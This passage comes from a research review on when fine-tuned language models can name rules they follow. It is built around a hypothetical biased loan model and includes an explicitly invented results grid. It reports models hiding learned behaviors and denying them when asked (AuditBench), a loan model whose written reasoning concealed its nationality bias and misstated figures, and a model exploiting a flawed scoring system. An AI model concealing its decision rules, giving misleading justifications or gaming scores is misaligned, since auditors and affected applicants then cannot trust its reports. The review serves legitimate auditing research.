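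They then trained the adapter on 37 general questions about the model's behavior, paired with the beginnings of answers that admitted to something unusual. None mentioned French. One penalty pushed the model's internal activity toward the learned direction, another kept the model describing behavior in English instead of acting it out, and a third term in the objective rewarded ordinary, fluent answers. The original fine-tuned weights stayed frozen.

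The adapter therefore makes the model more likely to report something unusual about itself and also strengthens the trace that training left. The experimenters tested the parts of the method on another version of the French model, where the full method gave correct English reports in 16.6% of individual answers. This fell to 4.8% without the push toward the learned direction, and to zero out of 500 with a random direction in its place. Without the reward for fluent answers, the model answered in French 498 times out of 500. Adding the direction to the model's activity while it answered, without training an adapter, gave a correct report for at most 8% of questions, compared with 89% for the adapter.

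The experimenters argue that if the adapter were simply repeating the training data, it would have worked as well at step 10 as at step 160. This is a good argument against copying, but it doesn't show that the model can name a behavior as soon as it learns it. The adapter gets its direction from the model's activity as the model prepares to answer. Before the model learns to switch to French, the adapter has little to strengthen, so the method almost guarantees that reports won't come before the behavior. The method also removes some obstacles that might delay an unaided report.

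### Why the unaided model's silence matters

The sweep measured only reports made with the adapter, so it can't show whether the French model reported the switch at step 120 without it. If the model did, that would be strong evidence against a delay. If it didn't, the results would instead show that researchers can extract information the model doesn't report without the adapter.

Without an adapter, the finished model, at step 160, gave a correct report for 27% of the questions. In a version of the experiment with a Gemma 4 model, the rate was 17% without an adapter and 51% with one. For two other behaviors, the Gemma models gave no correct reports without an adapter. For a third, a tendency to tell obvious lies, the rate without an adapter was 39%.

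Shenoy and colleagues' general adapter, which they did not train on this model, gave a correct report for only 13% of questions about the finished French model, worse than using no adapter. With a criterion of 50%, the same model would pass with its own adapter but fail with the general one or with none. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether their adapter gives a model special access to its own workings.

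The fine-tuning settings also made a large difference. In a related behavior, the model drops French phrases into English answers. The general adapter reported this behavior correctly on every question when the model had learned it through a small adapter, but on only 10% when the model had learned it through a larger one. The method that trains a new adapter for each model stayed between 61% and 81%.

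For the loan experiment, the biggest limitation is that reports only had to name the behavior to count as correct. "I switch to French" counted even if the answer didn't mention the marker, and many answers included a made-up condition, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. The loan equivalent would be "I reject some applicants", which is true but leaves out nationality, the part of the rule the auditor needs.

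A loan study could still use a reporting adapter alongside direct questions. If the model stated the nationality rule at step 500 with the adapter but not without it, more training on loans would not be the only way to get the model to name the rule. The researcher would also have to try the adapter on the control models trained at p = 0.5, in case they stated the same rule.

### Loan decisions that never mention the reason

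A real experiment in 2025 planted the same nationality rule, at p = 1. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on applications that listed age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. The reward depended only on the decision and the format of the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it used nationality.

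The model learned the rule within about 150 steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions matched the rule about 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the applicant's details. The results were essentially the same when the rule favored Americans.

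One pair of applications shows how the model justified its decisions. A 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 and spent $64,355, a deficit of $1,090. When the applicant was Canadian, the model called the deficit too small to be a major concern and approved the loan. When the applicant was American, it misstated the deficit as $1,190, described the risk of default as relatively high and rejected the loan.

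The experimenters also tested whether the decision depended on this written reasoning. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application while keeping the reasoning, and asked for a new decision. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The share fell to 75% when the model could add to the reasoning, and to about 37% when the experimenters kept only the first half and let the model write the rest. Nationality seems to have influenced the decision mostly by changing how the model wrote about the applicant's finances.

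That pattern might not last with longer training, though the experiment did not test this. A model that reads the nationality directly can't be misled by its own summary, so it might learn to rely less on the reasoning. The reasoning could then become even less informative about how the model decides, although the decisions would barely change.

This is the closest published match to the loan example, but it provides little evidence about the report threshold. The experimenters measured what the model wrote while deciding a case. They didn't ask it directly what decides a loan, and it might have answered "nationality" if they had. They also described the work as preliminary. When they tried other attributes, the model learned nearly all of the rules, but how often it cited the attribute changed only modestly, and the direction of the change depended on whether citing it had correlated with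 correct decisions before training.

### Games, table lookups and a lucky guess

In a 2026 study, experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks: sorting numbers, looking up colors in tables, playing a small board game and solving chess puzzles. The models had to answer without first writing any reasoning. At several points during training, the experimenters asked them to explain the rules and justify their answers.

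Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but explanations of chess and the board game did not improve. The board game is played on a 4-by-4 grid, and a player can capture the opponent only when moving from certain squares, which form a checkerboard pattern. The trained models gave incorrect rules, such as one about the square between the two pieces. Even when the experimenters used reinforcement learning and let the models reason before each move, neither model learned to state the rules correctly. Llama began to give false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept saying it didn't know the game.

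The models may not have learned the rule in any form they could report, so this may not be an unlimited delay. Because the game has only 480 positions, a model could play well by remembering good moves for many of them. The experimenters found that the models had learned their tasks narrowly and often did worse when the task changed slightly.

The table-lookup task shows the opposite risk. In an early version, the rule was addition, and the untrained model guessed it about as often as the trained model stated it. If the experimenters had questioned only the trained model, they might have reported that it learned to follow and name the rule at the same time. They changed the rule to subtracting the smaller number from the larger, which is harder to guess.

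Long training on chess also made the models prone to answering questions about chess with a move, even though the experimenters had mixed in ordinary instructions to prevent this. Without those instructions, the models lost all ability to explain.

### Self-ratings after training in both directions

Vaugrante and colleagues tested what happens when training removes a behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made the models give harmful answers on other subjects too. Then they trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six traits, such as honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst, the average self-rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after training on wrong answers or insecure code, and 0.19 after training on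 correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, self-ratings and harmful behavior had a rank correlation of 0.79.

The average hides a difference between the sizes. For the models trained on trivia, the scores before and after retraining were:

| Model | Harmful answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano (average) | 0.67 → about 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.20 |

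In the full-size model, behavior and self-rating improved together. In the smaller models, the self-ratings fell most of the way back while the behavior changed much less. An auditor who relied on those self-ratings would think that retraining had largely worked. A loan model could stop reporting that it favors Canadians while continuing to approve them, so a researcher who retrains a model at p = 0.5 should test its decisions as well as its answers.

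The gap is probably smaller than it appears, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each question. If retraining cut a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. A self-rating that tracked the model's typical behavior would fall much further than the harmfulness score.

Three stages are too few to show a delay during learning. The finished models would look the same whether the self-ratings rose before the harmful behavior or long after it. The size of the change also depended on the question. The models trained on trivia appeared most harmful when they chose between two labels and least harmful when they gave a number. Earlier work by the same researchers came closer to a sweep by training GPT-4o on datasets of between 10 and 1,000 wrong trivia answers. They found the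 most toxic behavior at 800 answers, but measured only the behavior. Asking those models for self-ratings would have shown whether the ratings and behavior changed at the same data volume.

### How much delay the evidence supports

| Experiment | When the behavior appeared | When accurate reports appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | By step 1,000 | Between steps 1,000 and 3,000 |
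| The same model, with reasoning | By step 1,000 | No clear delay |
| Atkinson and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B | During training | At the same time, or not at all |
| French switching, with an adapter | Between steps 100 and 120 | Between steps 100 and 120 |
| Loan approval | By about step 150 | Nobody asked directly |
| Chess and the board game | During training | Not by the end |
| Self-ratings of harmfulness | By the end of fine-tuning | By the end of fine-tuning |

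Only the first row shows an unaided model following a preference well and then, later in the same run, learning to describe it. This is good evidence that it can happen, but it comes from one run of one model, and the Gemma results make it hard to argue that this usually happens.

The French experiment doesn't contradict it. The Qwen3 model could also describe its preferences early when the researchers let it reason, and GPT-4o improved greatly after a little practice at reporting. These results suggest that a model often has the information before it can use it to answer a direct question. The length of the delay depends on how much help the model gets. An auditor with access to the weights and the training data could train an adapter, while a customer who can only chat with the model might wait much longer for the same answer or never get it.

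The tasks also differ in difficulty. Switching to French is a single, familiar behavior, while the character experiment required the model to give 500 weights. A nationality rule is closer in simplicity to switching to French, but the model must also identify a condition, which it did not have to do when reporting the switch to French. None of the experiments included counterexamples to the trained behavior, so they don't show whether a weaker correlation would lengthen the delay.

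## Why a model may follow a rule it cannot name

A loan model that rejects Americans but mentions only income may have learned the nationality rule in a form it can't put into words, or it may be able to name the rule but give a different answer. At least five explanations are worth testing, and several could apply to the same model. Almost all the evidence comes from training at p = 1, so the predictions below about weaker correlations are untested.

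### The rule may be in the wrong layers

If a rule is stored in later layers than the mechanisms that put information into words, it could change a model's decision without affecting how the model describes that decision. The best evidence for this is that Atkinson and colleagues got accurate self-reports from a 14-billion-parameter model when they trained only its early layers, but not when they trained all its layers.

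Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, saw something similar when they trained Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. The model almost never identified the function 3x + 2 when trained with an adapter on every layer, but usually did when trained with an adapter on a single early or middle layer. They suspect that the smaller adapters overfit less, so the location of the rule may not fully explain the difference.

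*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports weaker evidence of the same kind. For all five traits tested, fine-tuning passed on a preference for a particular animal more strongly when it changed only layers 0 to 13 than when it changed layers 0 to 27. However, the paper notes that a related pattern disappeared in later work with a better-tuned learning rate and enough data.

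Shenoy and colleagues looked for the missing information directly, in a model that added safety warnings to every sentence. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words would score highest there. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last one, and the model's answer didn't mention the habit. A small reporting adapter on one layer strengthened these words enough for them to reach the output. In this example, the information was lost before the output, which is a slightly different problem from being stored too late.

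If the rule's location in the network is the main obstacle to naming it, correlation strength should matter only indirectly. Two loan models that follow nationality equally strongly should name it equally often, even if one trained at p = 0.8 and the other at p = 1, provided that the rule ended up in the same layers. Training only early layers should lower the report threshold. If models trained this way followed the rule at p = 0.9 but still couldn't name it, location would not explain their failure.

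### Training may shift one general direction

Fine-tuning may also push the model's internal activity in a single direction, such as toward risk. If the model uses the same representation of risk to make choices and to describe itself, this push would change both. Broad traits would then be easy to report, but a conditional rule would be harder to report because it requires different behavior for different inputs.

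Wang and colleagues found such a push in models trained to make risky or safe choices. They compared what the adapter added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost along one line, although their size and sign could vary. A *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to the model's activity, worked about as well as the adapter. The vector from a safety-trained model favored "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages when they applied the logit lens to it.

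Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how little training a model needs before it can describe its own behavior. They used a rank-1 adapter on one layer, which multiplies a single fixed direction by a number that depends on the input. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers. They trained models to take financial risks, write insecure code, or steer users into saying "ring" or "spring". The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the behavior:

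| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The secret-word results are the least convincing. One question asked the model to choose its word from a list of ten that included "ring", and another told the model that the user had said "Ring" and asked how the model felt. A vector that made "ring" more likely could raise the score on the first question without the model recognizing any goal. The results for risk and code are stronger. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the risk vectors on the code questions and the code vectors on the risk questions, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as correct. The vectors for the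 two behaviors also pointed in largely unrelated directions, so a model that can describe its attitude to risk may still be unable to describe how it treats Americans.

None of these behaviors depended on a condition, whereas the loan rule depends on nationality. If the loan model learns from a balanced file with random exceptions, training pushes the log-odds of approval up for Canadians and down by the same amount for Americans, so the average push is zero at every p. A question about what decides a loan mentions no nationality, so it triggers neither push, and the model has no general shift to describe.

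This explanation therefore predicts poor reports of the nationality rule at every p, however strongly the model follows it. But if the file were unbalanced, with the bank approving 95% of Canadians and 65% of Americans, the log-odds of approval would be 2.94 and 0.62, with an average of 1.78. The model might then call itself lenient without mentioning nationality.

Wang and colleagues trained models on one conditional rule, to take risks only when a trigger was present. The models followed it almost perfectly on new examples, even with a fixed steering vector. The vector seems to have changed what the model paid attention to, so the difference in behavior came from the trigger. But when asked whether they had such a trigger, the trained models did worse than the original model. This resembles a loan model that follows the rule without naming it. The result isn't good evidence that single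 directions cause this failure, though, because ordinary adapters failed in the same way.

The experiments with fictitious characters show that a model can report far more than one general trait, since each model had to learn 500 weights. But every question named the character and the product, which may have helped the model recall the right preferences. Betley and colleagues suspect that models struggle when the question leaves out the cue. Their models could often recognize a trigger in a multiple-choice question but couldn't produce it in free text. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained to go from A to B tends to fail when asked to go from B to A. Adding some reversed training examples allowed the models to produce their triggers.

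The loan file likewise always goes from nationality to decision, while the report question goes from decision to nationality. If the trained model described how it treats Canadians much more accurately than control models did, but couldn't name what decides a loan, the reversal curse would be a likely reason. If it named nationality unprompted in a balanced file at well above the guess rate, both the reversal curse and the single-direction explanation would lose much of their support.

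### Traces that fade in mixed data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving evidence on how a general shift depends on the training data. The researchers compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, as each version read the first few words of unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 models, while the best investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%.

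The shift seems to arise because every training example shares a subject, so a constant push toward that subject reduces the training loss. In one test, researchers trained models on 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents made the traces much weaker, and after adding 40,000, the investigators could no longer reliably recover more than the general topic. Using fewer documents about the false facts also weakened the traces, but the models learned the facts less well.

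Unlike lowering p, adding unrelated documents adds no counterexamples. These experiments also measured what an outside tool could read, not what the model could say. The documents in a loan file are all about lending, whatever the value of p, so the tool might reveal that the model had trained on loans without revealing the nationality rule.

### A character or a habit

Another possibility is that training changes which character the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that models learn to simulate many characters from ordinary text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If loan training turned this assistant into a prejudiced loan officer, it might describe itself as one, but a model that had only learned to output "reject" after "American" would have no such character to describe.

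The claim that models can report only the character is a conjecture from a forum discussion of the paper by Betley and colleagues. A commenter suggested that training on risky choices narrows the model down to the kinds of people who take risks, and that such people say so when asked. The commenter predicted that models would be much worse at describing behavior unlike that of any character in their original training data. One of the paper's authors offered the secret-word game as a counterexample, since it is rare and has little to do with being bold or cautious. The commenter replied that a character trying to make someone say a word was not unusual.

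That exchange shows how hard the conjecture is to test, because almost any behavior can belong to some character. The randomly drawn preferences are harder for the conjecture to explain. Few stories give Macbeth a preference for a small condo with low ceilings, yet GPT-4o could partly report such preferences. But the training attached them to a named character, so a weaker form of the conjecture could still hold.

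For the loan model, it predicts a fairly sudden change as p rises. Suppose the model is choosing between a fair officer who approves half of each group and a prejudiced one who follows the nationality rule 90% of the time. If the exceptions are random, each application changes the log-odds in favor of the prejudiced officer by an average of

p ln(0.9/0.5) + (1 − p) ln(0.1/0.5)

At p = 0.73, the evidence favors neither the prejudiced officer nor the fair one. Over 1,000 applications, it favors the prejudiced officer by about 38 nats at p = 0.75 and the fair one by about 71 nats at p = 0.7. The model should start to follow the rule and name it at about the same point. A model could also allow for officers with milder prejudices, which would lower this point and make the change more gradual.

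A rule based on the color of the applicant's folder gives a better test, since few people care about folder color. If models followed the folder and nationality rules equally often and, after correcting for guesses, also named them equally often, the conjecture would look doubtful.

### Statements that are never rewarded

Reinforcement learning can make a statement more common only if the model sometimes produces it. Suppose one in 100,000 of a loan model's responses includes nationality as the reason for the decision, and training runs for 150 steps with 256 responses each. The chance that at least one of these 38,400 responses includes that reason is about 32%, and a single such response would have little effect.

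Even a model that sometimes gives the reason may get no extra reward for doing so. If finances don't predict the decision, reasoning from them earns an average reward of 0.5 on a balanced file, while citing nationality and acting on it earns p. The advantage is 0.5 at p = 1 but 0.1 at p = 0.6. It disappears once the model has learned to follow nationality without mentioning it, because responses then earn p whether or not they mention it. This explanation predicts that models will mention nationality less as p falls, unless they never mention it, in which case p makes no difference.

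The published loan experiment fits this account. Its model did not mention nationality, and it cited other attributes more or less often depending on whether citing them had coincided with correct decisions.

But this can't be the only reason models fail to name their rules. The recipe model that learned its ban by imitation also failed to name the banned ingredients, and the character models learned by imitation too, from single-letter answers. The explanation also applies most directly to what a model writes while deciding a case. When a model is asked separately how it decides, its answer may have other causes.

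A researcher could test this explanation by first training the model to cite each of the applicant's attributes equally often, regardless of the decision. Reinforcement learning would then have many responses about nationality to reward. If those responses received above-average reward but still became rarer, a shortage of responses to reward could not be the reason. The control models would need the same initial training, since it would make any model more likely to mention nationality.

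### The model may withhold the answer

A model may also have learned to deny things it could report. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where researchers inject the pattern for a concept, such as "bread", into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. Some older Claude models tended to decline to take part, but versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

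*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests this more directly in Gemma 3 27B by removing the direction in the model's activity associated with refusing requests. Detection of injected concepts then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%, so refusal was not the only obstacle. The paper also traces a mechanism that makes the model answer "no" unless earlier parts of the model detect something unusual. A model might therefore deny following a nationality rule because "no" is its usual answer to such questions, even if the rule isn't awkward to admit.

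Injected concepts are a poor substitute for a learned rule, and admitting to an odd thought is different from admitting to discrimination. AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them when questioned, is closer to the loan case. With Shenoy and colleagues' reporting adapter, 50 of the models correctly described their hidden behavior at least once. This shows that a model can keep information it has learned to deny, but not that models usually do so without such training.

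If the loan model withholds the nationality rule, it should name the folder rule more readily than the nationality rule, after correcting for guessing. The character conjecture predicts the opposite, and the two effects could cancel out. Removing the refusal direction would help separate them. If models are withholding the rule, the removal should make those that follow nationality more likely to say so at any p above the adoption threshold, with much less effect on controls trained at p = 0.5. An equal effect on both would mean that the removal only made models more likely to report following nationality, whether or not they do.

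Withholding might also cause naming to fall as p rises. For example, a model trained at p = 0.7 might report a slight preference for Canadians, while one trained at p = 1 might deny a much stronger one. None of the other explanations predicts this.

### What training to report changes

If models already have the relevant information, a little training in reporting it should help. *Self-Interpretability* found that it did, even for preferences that fine-tuning hadn't planted, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation between the preferences the models reported and those implied by their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could guide both the choices and the reports for these preferences, and some of the gain may come from learning to use the scale. The similar gain on randomly drawn preferences is therefore better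 evidence that the models had information they weren't reporting.

Shenoy and colleagues found that a very small change to a model can make its reports correct more often. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a rank-1 adapter on one layer performed 69% as well as a much larger adapter on every layer. A single fixed vector raised the rate of correct reports to 2.4 times the original. The single-layer adapters worked best in the middle layers. Very early layers may lack the higher-level features that the adapters rely on, while late layers may leave too little computation to turn the information into an answer. Such a small adapter could hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviors, so most of the information must already have been in the model.

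On AuditBench, an AI investigator with the reporting adapter identified 59% of the hidden behaviors within ten guesses, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The adapter was less effective at revealing why a model behaved as it did. One model had dozens of habits that all served to raise its score under a flawed scoring system. Its answers mentioned 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but even with the adapter they never mentioned the aim of getting high scores. A loan model's answers might similarly mention that it excuses small deficits but not that it does so only for Canadians.

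Part of the adapter's training also avoids the problem with reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't have to produce the true description itself. Shenoy and colleagues used pairs of better and worse descriptions, and some of the better ones were the true descriptions. An auditor could do the same with other planted rules and then test the model on nationality, since training on the nationality rule itself would teach the model the answer.

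### No dose-response evidence yet

Shenoy and colleagues don't break down the results for their "rare quirk" models by how often the quirk appeared in training, so these results provide no evidence on whether more demonstrations make a behavior easier to report. Each of the 100 models was trained on 10,000 responses, of which between 6% and 15% showed the quirk. Another 56 models had harmful behavior in 25%, 38% or 75% of their training examples. Those results aren't broken down by percentage either, and the number of distracting behaviors changed along with the percentage.

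The team released its models and adapters, so someone could still do the analysis. It would have to account for how often each model shows its quirk, because some of the rare-quirk models never did, and a model that never adds made-up times to its answers can't correctly report doing so. Even then, the result would be about how many examples show a behavior, not about p. The other 85% to 94% of responses were ordinary and didn't contradict a rule the way a rejected Canadian does.

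### Does a correct answer show self-knowledge?

A model may report its rule correctly without special access to its own workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues against counting a report as introspection if a third party could reach the same answer just as easily. For example, a loan model might infer that it favors Canadians from the fact that lending is often discriminatory, but another chatbot could make the same inference.

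Using random preferences answers part of this objection. A model can't use common sense to work out whether it learned to prefer high or low ceilings, and the original GPT-4o models could barely guess which. *Self-Interpretability* also cites earlier work in which models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same answers could. But a model can do this by working out its answer and then describing it, which doesn't require knowing why it gave that answer.

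The forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes a harder problem. A report can be faithful without being grounded, meaning that it is correct and impossible to guess but does not depend on the preference. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their results could arise this way. Atkinson and colleagues raise a similar possibility for models that describe themselves accurately but seem to use different weights for choosing and reporting.

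Lindsey requires a model's description of its internal state to be more than accurate. The description must change if the state changes, and the model must not simply infer it from its earlier answers. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before saying so. This last requirement excludes cases where a model pushed to say "love" answers "I am thinking about love" only because that word has become more likely.

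A model reaches the report threshold when it states the rule correctly more often than the guess rate, whatever produced its statements. But an auditor also needs to know whether those statements will stay correct. A researcher could find the part of the loan model's activity through which nationality affects its decisions, remove it, and ask the model again what decides a loan. If the model now treats both groups alike but still says that it favors Canadians, its report did not depend on the preference and may not stay correct.

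## Mapping both thresholds and comparing them fairly

No published study appears to have varied correlation strength, data volume and training length together while measuring both whether models adopt the rule and whether they can report it. *Chunky Post-Training* varied the numbers of two kinds of training example in a grid, but measured only behavior. The loan example below illustrates what a full study would involve, and all of its results are invented.

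### A grid of 120 runs

The researcher uses the version of the loan file in which income explains every exception to the nationality rule, with these settings:

| Dial | Settings |
|---|---|
| Correlation strength (p) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1 |
| Data volume (N) | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 |
| Training length | 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps of 20 applications |

Six values of p, four data volumes and five seeds make 120 runs. The researcher saves each run at six points and finishes each saved copy with its own learning-rate cooldown, which gives 720 models to evaluate. The researcher then tests each model on 200 pairs of applications and asks it 100 questions about how it decides, which produces 288,000 decisions and 72,000 answers in total. The 20 runs at p = 0.5 are controls.

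The six models from one run share their data and starting weights, so the 720 evaluations are not independent. The researcher should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

After 125 steps, the four data volumes should give the same results, because every model has seen 2,500 applications exactly once, whatever the size of its file. A difference larger than the variation between seeds would suggest a mistake in building the files.

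Adoption is the net flip rate minus that of the controls, and report is the share of free descriptions that give both the attribute and the direction, corrected for guessing. Both are about zero for a model that never saw the rule, and both have a criterion of 50%. These are the averages for N = 10,000, with adoption first and report second:

| p | 125 steps | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
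| 1 | 30 / 0 | 70 / 5 | 90 / 20 | 95 / 45 | 95 / 70 | 95 / 80 |
| 0.95 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 5 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 35 | 80 / 60 | 70 / 70 |
| 0.9 | 20 / 0 | 55 / 5 | 75 / 10 | 70 / 25 | 60 / 35 | 40 / 60 |
| 0.8 | 10 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 | 25 / 15 | 15 / 20 |
| 0.7 | 5 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In each column, the researcher can estimate where each measure passes 50%. Fitting a curve would be better, but drawing a straight line between neighboring values is enough here:

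| Threshold in p | 125 steps | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Report | None | None | None | None | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The researcher plots both rows as lines, with training length on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis. Models above both lines follow and name the rule, and models below both do neither. Models above only the adoption line follow the rule without naming it, and models above only the report line name it without following it. At training lengths with no report threshold, every model above the adoption line follows the rule without naming it.

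All four outcomes occur in this example. At p = 0.9, models follow the rule from 250 to 2,000 steps without naming it. By 4,000 steps they name it, but they rely more on income and no longer meet the criterion for following nationality. An auditor questioning the model would miss the bias at 1,000 steps and learn of it at 4,000, after it had partly faded.

That last cell needs more seeds. If the five runs have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each average has a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 points, so neither 40% nor 60% is clearly different from 50%.

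Data volume adds another set of boundaries. At 2,000 steps, the thresholds might be:

| N | Passes through the file | Counterexamples at p = 0.9 | Adoption threshold | Report threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The gap shrinks from 0.14 with the smallest file to 0.02 with the largest, almost entirely because the adoption threshold rises. A researcher who tested only one file size could therefore report either a large gap between following the rule and naming it or almost none, depending on the size chosen.

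### Searching for a threshold by repeated halving

A researcher who wants only one threshold can use binary search, starting with the range from 0.5 to 1 and testing the midpoint, 0.75. If adoption is below 50% there, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is at 0.875. Each test halves the range, so four tests reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.03.

For N = 10,000 and 2,000 steps, estimating the values between the grid's settings gives this search:

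| Test at p | Adoption | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 51% | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 29% | 0.8125 to 0.875 |
| 0.84375 | 40% | 0.84375 to 0.875 |

With five seeds per test, this takes 20 runs. Finding the report threshold as well takes ten more, because the two searches share their first two tests. The total is 30 runs, the same as the grid uses for one data volume. Halving locates both thresholds more precisely than the grid does, but only at one training length, while the grid covers six.

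The search also depends heavily on noisy results near the threshold. If the five runs at 0.875 happened to average 45%, the search would move upward and end with a range of 0.875 to 0.906. That range narrowly misses the threshold of 0.87, and the later tests would not reveal the mistake.

A more serious problem arises when the curve crosses the criterion twice. At p = 0.9 in the invented grid, adoption is below 50% at both 125 and 4,000 steps but above it in between. A search over training length that began by checking the two ends would find no threshold.

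Real curves can rise and then fall. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers that contained no German. One copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote lists for a user called Michael, and an ordinary copy wrote lists for other users. They kept the total at 30,000 lists, varied the share written by the German copy, and measured how often the trained model answered Michael's ordinary questions in German. The rate was 0% when the German copy wrote none of the lists, peaked at 58.7% when it wrote 30%, and was 0% again when it wrote all of them.

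They suggest that when every list mentions Michael, the training data gives the model no reason to connect German with Michael rather than with the task. Lists for other users provide the contrast. A loan file containing only approved Canadians has the same problem, since a model could learn to approve everyone. This experiment varied the share of examples that carried the trigger, which is different from p, but a researcher could easily search over that share too.

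The shape of the curve can also depend on the other settings. A smaller Gemma model showed the same rise and fall with 30,000 lists, but with 100,000 lists, all from the German copy, it answered Michael in German 74% of the time in one run.

Reports could also cross a criterion more than once, as the early fall and later recovery in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment suggest. It is therefore safer to run a coarse grid first and use halving only between two settings where the grid shows a single crossing. In the loan example, the grid places the adoption threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 at 2,000 steps. Two more tests, totaling ten runs, would narrow that range to a width of 0.025.

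### How one quantity can produce two thresholds

In the grid, the adoption threshold at 2,000 steps is 0.87 and the report threshold is 0.93. This gap doesn't show that following the rule requires less learning than naming it, because two tests of the same learning can reach 50% at different settings if one is noisier, harder or scored more strictly.

Suppose the loan model learns only a link between nationality and approval. Let the link's strength be x = 2p − 1, which rises steadily from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1. The same link affects both the model's decisions and its descriptions.

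When the researcher swaps the nationality in an application, the decision changes in the expected direction with probability x. To describe the rule correctly, the model has to give the attribute and the direction. If it gets each right with probability x, independently of the other, the whole description is right with probability x². Here is where different ways of scoring the same model would place the threshold:

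| Test | Score | p at which the score reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes with nationality | x | 0.75 |
| Answer gives attribute and direction | x² | 0.85 |
| Same, but 30% of answers are unreadable | 0.7x² | 0.92 |
| At least one of five readable answers is right | 1 − (1 − x²)⁵ | 0.68 |

For example, x² reaches 0.5 when x is about 0.71, which corresponds to p = 0.85. Either of the middle two tests would lead a researcher to conclude that the model follows the rule before it can name it, while the last test would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the model has only one link, which strengthens gradually.

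The last test uses the same any-of-five scoring as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, which illustrates how a model could pass 90% of questions with only 45% of its individual answers correct.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Chapman and Chapman pointed out that if patients do worse than other people on two tests, the more reliable test will show the larger deficit, even if the patients have no special difficulty with what it measures. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, likewise warned that an apparent difference in one ability can arise because one task separates people better than the other.

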